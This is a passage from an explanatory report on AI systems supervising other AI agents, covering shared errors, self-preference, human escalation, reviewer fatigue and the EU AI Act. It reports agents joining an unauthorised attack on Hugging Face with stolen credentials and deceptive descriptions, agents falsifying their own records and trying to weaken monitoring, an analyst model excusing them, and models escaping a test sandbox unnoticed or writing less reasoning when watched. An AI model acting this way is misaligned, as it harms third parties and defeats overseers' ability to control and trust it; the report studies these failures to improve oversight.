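A supervisor can also catch errors it would have made itself, if it has better evidence or an easier question. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes several ways to do this with a single model. The verifier can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate where they differ. It can also focus on one claim, look up a source the attempts missed, or use a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures.

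A model seems to gain little from reviewing its work in a new session if it has no new evidence. In Song's tests, Claude did about as well in the original conversation as in a new session, and it found largely the same errors.

In the hiring pipeline, even a supervisor that checks Nowak's CV may repeat the reading agent's mistake about *licencjat* if both use the same model. Checking a published list of foreign qualifications would help more, because the list doesn't come from the model. The employer could also ask the model a narrower question, such as what kind of qualification a *licencjat* from a Polish university is. The model may well know the answer but fail to use it when summarising a whole CV.

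Some shared mistakes come from misunderstanding the task, and these are harder to fix with more evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra as verifiers. Terra corrected some of Luna's mistakes in finding and using evidence, but both models read requirements too literally and misjudged which source should settle a question.

### Tests, rules and people

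When a supervisor runs a program, the result doesn't depend on any model's opinion of the code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks. When a check reported an error, there was one about 93% of the time, but the checks missed many errors.

A test's result can be independent of an agent's judgement even if the agent chose what to test. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check that an agent had changed a user's location but not their name or email address. Claude Opus 4.8's program didn't properly check the name and email address, and it accepted 12 of 18 faulty cases. Kimi K3's program checked them and accepted only two. If an agent misunderstands a requirement and also writes the test for it, the test will probably contain the same mistake.

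Fixed rules can catch defects that several AI judges miss. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two OpenAI models checked files of evidence about work on computer networks. The researchers had planted one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, in each of 24 files. Both models accepted all 24, so using a second model caught nothing more. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six files without defects. The comparison favours the rules, because the researchers wrote them for these four kinds of defect. Still, an employer can write similar rules for faults it already knows about. Once somebody discovers that the pipeline misreads the *licencjat*, for example, a rule can send every CV containing that word for a closer check.

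People seem to provide more independent judgements than models. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence datasets, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. The human estimate uses random draws from the 100 labels for each item, so it describes people who never discussed their answers. A recruiter who knows Polish universities could recognise Nowak's degree immediately, but would have to read her CV to do so.

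## Do supervisors take the side of the agents they check?

A supervisor can correctly identify what an agent did and still judge it too leniently. Suppose the reading agent in the invented pipeline skipped the second page of a CV and noted that the page was unlikely to matter. The quality supervisor might report that the agent had sensibly focused on the essentials. This differs from the correlated errors in the previous section because the supervisor has detected the omission but accepted the agent's justification for it.

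### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

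METR's inquiry had three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR had AI read most of about 1,300 transcripts, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, puts the transcripts at the length of 10,000 novels, and the investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents under investigation had sent each other. The analysis agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI supplied the computing free.

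Sol went through the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Further analysis agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, sometimes sent sub-agents to read whole transcripts, and wrote up their conclusions in well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages, but for several of the twelve searches they had no time to read much of the analysis. So Sol largely decided which parts of the record a person would see and how to describe them.

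### Two analysts and one deceptive act

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and gave it a false, harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

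The investigators then asked a second analysis agent to review the case. It replied that the first analyst may have been too severe, because the agent had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might have had the code owner's approval too. The board was the message board where the agents were organising the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved.

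The second opinion made the assessment worse. An employer that sent doubtful cases to a second supervisor of the same kind could also get a worse assessment, and would probably be more confident in it.

Sol's bias may not always have favoured the agents. Wijk and colleagues also worried that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Both problems could have the same cause, since an analyst that accepts an agent's account of itself will repeat its exaggerated claims as well as its excuses.

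### What the investigators could and couldn't check

Wijk and colleagues did not see either analyst tell an outright lie, and they had no specific evidence that either understated the deception on purpose. But they couldn't rule out that Sol had lied or deliberately misled them elsewhere, and they weren't confident they would have noticed.

The investigators had particular reason for concern because Sol had taken part in the incident. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators weren't allowed to use. In the largest set of transcripts, 122 of 1,196 were Sol's own. Sol was therefore selecting and summarising evidence about an incident it had been involved in, which no ordinary inquiry would allow even a minor participant to do.

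This objection is a strong criticism of the method. If models did protect each other, an investigation that relied on one of them would fail in the cases where it mattered most. Wijk and colleagues themselves make the similar point that reading the transcripts could have made collusion more salient to Sol.

The objection is less convincing as an explanation of the slant they observed, because a different model had produced most of the transcripts and there was no comparison with an analyst from another company. Sol may be just as charitable to any agent whose reasoning it reads at length. Poor judgement is another possible explanation, since the analysts also made errors that helped nobody. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Better prompts reduced the problems somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues believe a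 reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

The AI's work was most dependable when somebody could check it against a fact. To find out whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, the investigators told an analysis agent to find who had written each of 100 random messages. It found the exact action behind 93 and the probable or certain author of six more. The investigators also used AI to help estimate when each action took place. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the surrounding ones, the median error was about 12 seconds.

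Even factual searches could miss a lot, though. In an earlier and smaller set of transcripts, an analysis agent identified who wrote 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and OpenAI later did so for 6. An early search for deception also missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A search designed to find such falsification found at least 96 affected transcripts, but still missed some that the investigators knew about.

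No comparable test exists for whether a summary describes an agent's motives fairly, so a person would have to read the whole transcript to check. Albergotti, who reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", concludes that using AI to oversee AI fell short. That seems a fair verdict on the analysts' judgement. But the investigators also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time without AI, so the realistic alternative was to know much less about the incident.

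### Self-preference

Researchers have studied a narrower form of favouritism called self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or that of its model family. This matters because companies often use related models as agent and supervisor. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

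The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to judge summaries of news articles, some written by the judge itself and others by people or other models. The judges favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time without special training. When the researchers trained the weaker models to recognise their own summaries better, those models' preference for them grew roughly in proportion. This suggests that recognising its own text makes a model favour it more.

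These models are now very old, but later work found the same tendency. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared nine AI judges' scores with experts' ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically overrated their own answers and those of related models.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations for *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. Candidates who used the evaluating model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The disadvantage for candidates who wrote their own CVs was greatest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

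In the invented pipeline, this effect should be weaker at the scoring stage, because the reading agent rewrites every CV as a summary, so the scoring agent sees much the same style for everyone. But if the quality supervisor uses the same model as the reading agent, self-preference could make it too lenient with all 10,000 summaries it checks each week.

### Bias or better work?

A judge that prefers its own answers may simply be right. If a strong model competes with weaker ones, its answers will often be the best, and an impartial judge would choose them too. To separate bias from quality, researchers need an independent measure of how good the work is. One simple version is

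self-preference = (judge's score for its own work − people's score for it) − (judge's score for others' work − people's score for that)

Suppose a judge gives its own summaries an average of 8.0 out of 10 and other models' summaries 6.8, while people give them 7.5 and 6.7. The judge scores its own summaries 1.2 points higher than the others, but people also score them 0.8 points higher, so only the remaining 0.4 points count as self-preference. This estimate depends on the human ratings being accurate, and a confident style can influence people too.

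*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be verified. Much of capable models' preference for their own answers was legitimate, because those answers were better. But the models also sometimes chose their own wrong answer over another model's right one. Stronger models did this less often because they made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they favoured themselves more. Models were less likely to favour their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

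Even a judge's preference for its own wrong answers may not be favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it may also fail to recognise the right answer. They therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer. If the rates were 60% and 55%, for example, only the difference of 5 percentage points could be due to self-preference. With this comparison, only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

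So the early results probably overstated the bias, but some of it seems to be real. For an employer, the reason a supervisor passes bad work affects the remedy more than the harm. If it passes a bad summary because it recognises its own style, having another model rewrite the text first might help. If it can't detect the error, changing the style won't help, and the check needs better evidence or a different reviewer.

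The bias that Chen and colleagues found is also harder to correct than a constant bonus for familiar text, because it is strongest when the model has made a mistake. A constant bonus would be fairly easy to correct. If the supervisor scored every summary half a point too high, the employer could raise its threshold by half a point.

### Checking one's own work

In self-review, the agent that did the work also checks it, often in the same conversation. The results can be very different from those of a separate supervisor that uses the same model. In Arslan's disaster simulation, a single agent flagged under 1% of its own decisions on each rule, while separate auditors flagged 7% to 62%.

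Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated part of this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models judged the same coding and tool-use actions in two settings. In one, the action appeared earlier in the conversation as something the model had just done. In the other, a user presented it in a new conversation. The models missed more risky or incorrect actions in the first setting. Telling a model that it had produced an action did not make it more lenient. The leniency therefore seems to come from the structure of the conversation, and labelling an action as the model's own isn't a good way to test for it.

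Tsui (2025) found a similar gap in *Self-Correction Bench*. He placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, and fourteen open models corrected roughly two thirds fewer of them in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the answer removed most of the difference, so the models must have been able to recognise many of the errors they had let stand. These models did not use extended reasoning, and models that do may recheck their answers in this way without a prompt.

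A new session made little difference in Song's tests, perhaps because Song had planted the errors, so Claude had not already argued for them. Claude also had an explicit instruction to review the work.

A separate session is still a sensible minimum for the invented employer, since it takes little effort and sometimes helps a lot. But it removes only the leniency that comes from the conversation. If the new session begins with the reading agent's notes on why it left out a degree, the supervisor may still accept those reasons, as Sol did with the transcripts. The supervisor would do better to read the CV and list the qualifications before opening the summary.

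### Agents are becoming harder to monitor

A supervisor that relies on an agent's own account also depends on how much that account reveals. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, has been one of the most useful kinds of evidence.

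*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 gives the main results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

AISI measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down, using mathematics problems graded by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A supervisor reading such a model's chain of thought might find no trace of a fairly long calculation. This gives the supervisor less to check, though it doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything.

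Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a researcher tells them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

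AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to take part. If it made an attempt in all the remaining runs, it succeeded unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. The increase over earlier models is still worrying, because the worker agent's refusals are not evidence that the monitor is effective.

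Models also often consider whether they are being tested. In one evaluation before its release, Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. The thought may be reasonable in an artificial exercise, and a model can have it without acting on it. But if it does affect what the model does, a supervisor could see better behaviour in tests than in real work. OpenAI found such a change in its own tests, where agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

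The developers' reports mostly agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI also says its agents tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. But their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

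*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), from OpenAI, finds that models can do more without written reasoning if they are better at predicting text or have certain designs. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

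AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The effect on a supervisor depends on how much it relies on reading other agents' reasoning. The invented employer's quality supervisor would lose little, because it can check Nowak's summary against her CV without seeing the reading agent's reasoning. Wijk and colleagues would have lost far more, because they used the agents' written reasoning to find out why hundreds of agents had joined an attack despite knowing it was outside their task.

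## When should a case go to a human, and does human review work?

Supervising agents miss faults, repeat the worker agents' mistakes and sometimes approve faulty work because the worker agent gave a justification for it, so most designs leave some decisions to a person. Escalating a case takes that person's time and helps only if they catch the fault.

### When a review is worth its cost

An employer should escalate a case when

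chance of a fault × chance that the person catches it × harm avoided > cost of the review

Suppose a review costs the invented employer €5 of a recruiter's time, a missed serious error does €500 of harm, and recruiters catch 80% of the errors in the files they read. The threshold is then 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%, so Agnieszka Nowak's application should go to a recruiter if the chance that the pipeline has made a serious error in it is higher than that.

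This threshold is low enough to justify many false alarms, so flags are still well worth reviewing when only 17% of them are right. The rule can also determine how strict the supervisor should be. In the earlier example with four settings, lowering the cutoff for a flag from a score of 6 to 3 added files that were worth reading, because about 2% of them were faulty. The files added by lowering it to 1 were not worth reading, because only 0.07% of them were faulty.

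The result depends on whose harm the employer counts. Most of the €500 might be Nowak's loss, which the employer doesn't pay. If the employer counted only its own costs, say €50, the threshold would rise to 12.5%, and far fewer candidates would get a review.

### When the supervisor's confidence is wrong

To apply the rule, the employer needs the chance of a fault, which it may take from the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor reports a 0.5% chance of a fault in each of 4,000 applications, but 3% are actually faulty. Under the rule, the employer sends none of them to a recruiter, although reviewing them all would have cost €20,000 and avoided €48,000 of harm. If the supervisor instead reported 3% when the true rate was 0.5%, the employer would spend €20,000 to avoid €8,000 of harm.

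A consistent error like this is fairly easy to correct. Once people have checked a sample of the 4,000 files, the employer can read "0.5%" as 3%. Correction is much harder if the supervisor's confidence has little to do with whether it is right.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to pick the better of two chatbot answers and state its confidence. It agreed with people 72.4% of the time, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too confident. It was also barely more confident when right than when wrong, with an AUROC of 0.55. Newer models may do better, but an employer would have to check this on its own cases.

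Agreement between several judges can't safely replace confidence. When all nine judges in Kohli's main test agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, seven times the 1.25% threshold.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues developed a method that accepts an AI judge's verdict only when the judge is likely to agree with people. Their judges compare two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and predict which one people would prefer.

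One way to estimate the judge's confidence is to give it a few example choices made by one person, ask it to judge a new pair, then repeat this with examples from up to five people and average the results. Confidence is high only if the judge's simulations of these people agree. This method reduced the average gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy to 9.5 points and raised the AUROC to 0.72.

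They then set a confidence threshold using about 500 cases that people have labelled. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it gradually, checking each time how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. They stop when the true disagreement rate could plausibly exceed the limit they have set, and keep the last threshold that passed. For example, suppose the limit is 10% and the judge disagrees with people on 16 of the 200 labelled cases above a threshold. The observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be 11%, so they reject that threshold.

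The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

and it holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here α is the rate of disagreement that the user will accept, and δ is the risk that the labelled sample was misleading. The researchers set δ to 10%.

Each case goes first to a cheap model, to save money, and then to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is too low. This is what "escalate" means in the paper's title. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the case gets no verdict, and a pipeline could send it to a person.

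The table compares the method with simpler ones over 1,000 random splits of the data into labelled and test cases. The target was 90% agreement with people for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

| Method | Summaries decided | Runs that met the target | Chatbot answers decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo decides when its own probability reaches the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
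| GPT-4 Turbo, with a threshold that makes no allowance for luck | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Jung and colleagues' full method | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The full method met its target in about 91% of runs, as expected with a δ of 10%. Without the allowance for luck, the judge decided a similar share of cases but missed the target about half the time. Only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts on chatbot answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, but simulating five people still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every case. With one simulated person, the method cost about a third less than GPT-4 Turbo alone and still decided 60.9% of the cases.

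This would only partly solve the invented employer's problem. If the method left the same share of cases undecided as it did with the summaries, recruiters would have to decide roughly 4,430 applications a week, which would take 369 hours. A 90% guarantee also allows errors in a tenth of the accepted verdicts, eight times the 1.25% threshold. To guarantee an error rate of 1.25% with the same δ, the employer would need at least 184 labelled cases above the confidence threshold, with no disagreements.

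The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. It would no longer hold if the employer changed the reading agent's model, began hiring in another country, or received CVs with hidden instructions to the judge. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by labelling answers from some chatbots and testing the judges on answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But all the answers came from the same collection of conversations, so this was a much milder change than a candidate trying to fool the judge.

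The guarantee is also about agreement with human labels, which may be wrong. If the recruiters who labelled the cases didn't recognise a *licencjat* as a degree, a judge that made the same mistake would count as correct.

Finally, the guarantee is an average over all accepted verdicts, so it can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the judge accepts all 10,000 cases, 500 of which involve foreign degrees. If it is wrong about 250 of those and 250 of the others, it is right 95% of the time and meets a 90% target, but it is wrong about half the candidates with foreign degrees, like Nowak.

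### Fixed categories and random samples

An employer can also send every decision of a certain kind to a person, whatever the supervisor's confidence. The escalation rule itself leads to this when the possible harm is very large. If an error did €500,000 of harm instead of €500, the threshold would be one in 80,000, and nobody could show that a supervisor's confidence was that accurate. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its automatic check did far better than people in its own experiment.

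A fixed category is easy to explain, and an overconfident supervisor can't bypass it, but the category is hard to choose. "Every rejection" would cover most of the 10,000 applications. "Every rejection in which the summary lacks a required qualification" would be more manageable, but it would miss rejections in which the summary lists the wrong degree.

A random sample of the cases that passed can find faults that nobody anticipated in cases the supervisor was confident about. If 1% of the passed applications were faulty, each review would cost €5 and avoid only €4 of harm on average, but the sample would still be worth paying for because it tests the numbers used in the escalation rule. If a recruiter found no errors in 300 randomly chosen files, the employer could be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% contained an error the recruiter would notice.

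### How oversight wears people down

The escalation rule assumed that recruiters catch 80% of errors. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to expect a much lower figure. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because using agents wears down the attention and skill that a person needs to supervise them.

Their argument begins with approval fatigue. As Anthropic describes it, people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's verdict, makes this worse. So does anchoring, in which people who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to end up close to it.

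Over time, people who no longer do the work may lose the ability to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "irony of automation". The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, agents could also learn to produce work that gets even less scrutiny.

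Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed and observed developers and found that they use shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. They also did a good deal of oversight before anything went wrong, by setting limits and planning the work with the agent.

The evidence for fatigue and automation bias is stronger than the evidence for lasting harm. Much of the research on lost skills concerns older automation or chatbots. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite as initial evidence a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but they don't test it.

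*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that this can be well under way before any failure gets through. If so, an employer may not notice the problem for a long time, and a year without incidents is weak evidence that the reviewers are paying attention.

### How many faults people catch

By August 2026, users of Claude Code were approving 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But about a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

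Anthropic's experiment is more informative. Its 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. If recruiters caught only 13.6% of errors, the escalation threshold in the hiring example would rise from 1.25% to 7.4%.

In this experiment, these testers would also have added little to the automatic check. The check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of the 116 that it allowed. The check and the testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

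People do better when they have more time and a reason to examine the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

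Participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, so a reviewer's confidence is no more reliable than a model's. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although finding a defect also creates work. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

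In another third of the tasks, the tests failed visibly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must follow as they happen. The programming experiment gives the objection some support. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and their confidence was hardly better calibrated than before. But employers could give their reviewers similarly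 quick feedback.

People and agents can also notice different things. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments. These shares are low partly because the agents caught many errors themselves, mostly by reading code and logs. The person saw in plots of the results that the measurements were 0.05 mm apart, although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm, which led an agent to correct the code. The person also made mistakes, once telling the agents they had collected no data when the files were already on the disk.

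### Human review of biased recommendations

The research closest to the hiring pipeline suggests that human review may do little to correct bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Participants had four minutes, and in most rounds they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI.

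Without AI recommendations, people choosing job candidates favoured white candidates about as often as the others. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a high-status job, they chose a white majority 90% of the time. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, they chose a majority from that group about 91% of the time. When the AI's bias was more moderate, their choices closely matched its recommendations. Even people who called the recommendations poor often followed them.

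Participants had little reason to reject the AI's recommendations. The candidates were equally good, so a recommendation was a convenient tiebreaker, and few participants had much hiring experience. A recruiter might well overrule a recommendation that was clearly wrong. But bias often determines the choice between closely matched candidates, where each of the reviewer's decisions looks reasonable.

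When people took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing, they seemed to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13 percentage points more often in some decisions. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that such a test would help.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't judge a case from the agent's account alone, but the full trace is usually too long to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem, each with 12 people and an agent that operates a web browser.

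In the first study, participants could read every step and look at screenshots, but they still missed small errors that spoiled the result. One person believed the log when it showed that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket contained only two. In the second study, researchers compared three kinds of summary. A list of the task's requirements worked best, and a flowchart of the agent's steps worked worst. People often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made this more likely.

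The third experiment tested an interface that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. With only 12 participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

For Nowak's case, a recruiter would need to see:

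- the requirement in question, which is a degree in finance or a related subject
- the education section of her CV, beside the agent's summary of it
- the assumption behind the summary, which is that a *licencjat* is a licence
- what will happen if the recruiter does nothing, and what the recruiter can change

The recruiter doesn't need to know about her dialysis, and should ideally judge her qualifications before seeing her score of 58. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such pre-commitment, in which people record their own view before they see the AI's. Their advice fits the results of the hiring experiment, where people favoured neither group until they saw a recommendation.

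The reviewer also needs enough time and a reason to object. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should not review work they benefit from approving, and that employers should drop targets that reward speed. A recruiter who has to clear 100 files a day will find it hard to send many back.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it operates.

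The law goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can make exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers this requirement disproportionate.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every decision by other high-risk systems, and it sets no minimum share of faults that reviewers must catch. Recruiters whose employer has trained them and given them a stop button might therefore still approve almost everything. Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it, since some participants in the hiring experiment followed recommendations they considered poor.

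These rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for AI used in employment, which counts as high-risk, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

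### Fewer, better-chosen escalations

When reviewers' attention is limited, sending them fewer cases can help them catch more faults. In the earlier example with four settings, flagging scores of 6 or more gave the recruiter 189 files with 90 faults. Flagging scores of 3 or more gave 593 files with 98 faults, which was worthwhile if the recruiter caught the same share of faults at both settings. But people may miss more when they have more files to check. A recruiter who caught 80% of the faults in the smaller pile would find 72. They would need to catch about 73% to find as many in the larger pile, and at 60% they would find only 59.

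The kind of decision also matters. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught, but it does suggest that they read the plans. Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. A recruiter who reviews a batch of summaries together might notice that six foreign degrees are missing, but see nothing odd in any single summary.

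Their other proposals include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The proposals draw on research in other fields, and nobody has yet shown that they work in combination for people who oversee agents.

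Relying on a few escalations is risky because the supervisor usually chooses them, so the faults it passes with confidence never reach a person. If it makes the same mistake about the *licencjat* as the reading agent, the recruiter will never see Nowak's file, even with plenty of time and an excellent display.

The cases that reach people may also be unusually hard. Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with each other less about the chatbot answers the study's method had declined to judge (81.5%) than about those it had judged (90.2%). A recruiter who catches 80% of errors in ordinary files could catch far fewer in escalated ones, so the employer should use the catch rate for escalated files in the rule.

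Fewer reviews also mean less practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The invented employer could have its recruiters assess some randomly chosen applications each week from the original documents, before seeing any summary or score. The recruiters would maintain their skills and also check some applications the supervisor had passed. If Nowak's application were among them, the recruiter would first read her CV, which lists her degree.

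## How can the supervisors themselves be tested?

A supervisor's flags don't show which faults it missed or how many, so an employer needs other ways to find out how well it works. There are three main tests.

| Test | What the employer does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Puts errors of its own making among the cases | The detection rate for those kinds of error |
| Random sample | Asks people to label cases, including ones the supervisor passed | The real fault rate, the false alarm rate and, with enough cases, the detection rate |
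| Repeated test | Runs the same cases again after a change | Drift, meaning a change in the supervisor's error rates |

### Planted faults

To test its quality supervisor, the invented employer could take summaries that recruiters have already checked and introduce errors, such as deleting a degree or turning three years of experience into eight. It would then count how many of the damaged summaries the supervisor flags. The test should also include undamaged summaries, because otherwise a supervisor that flagged everything would get a perfect result. The employer should run the test in a copy of the pipeline, so that no candidate gets a letter based on a false summary.

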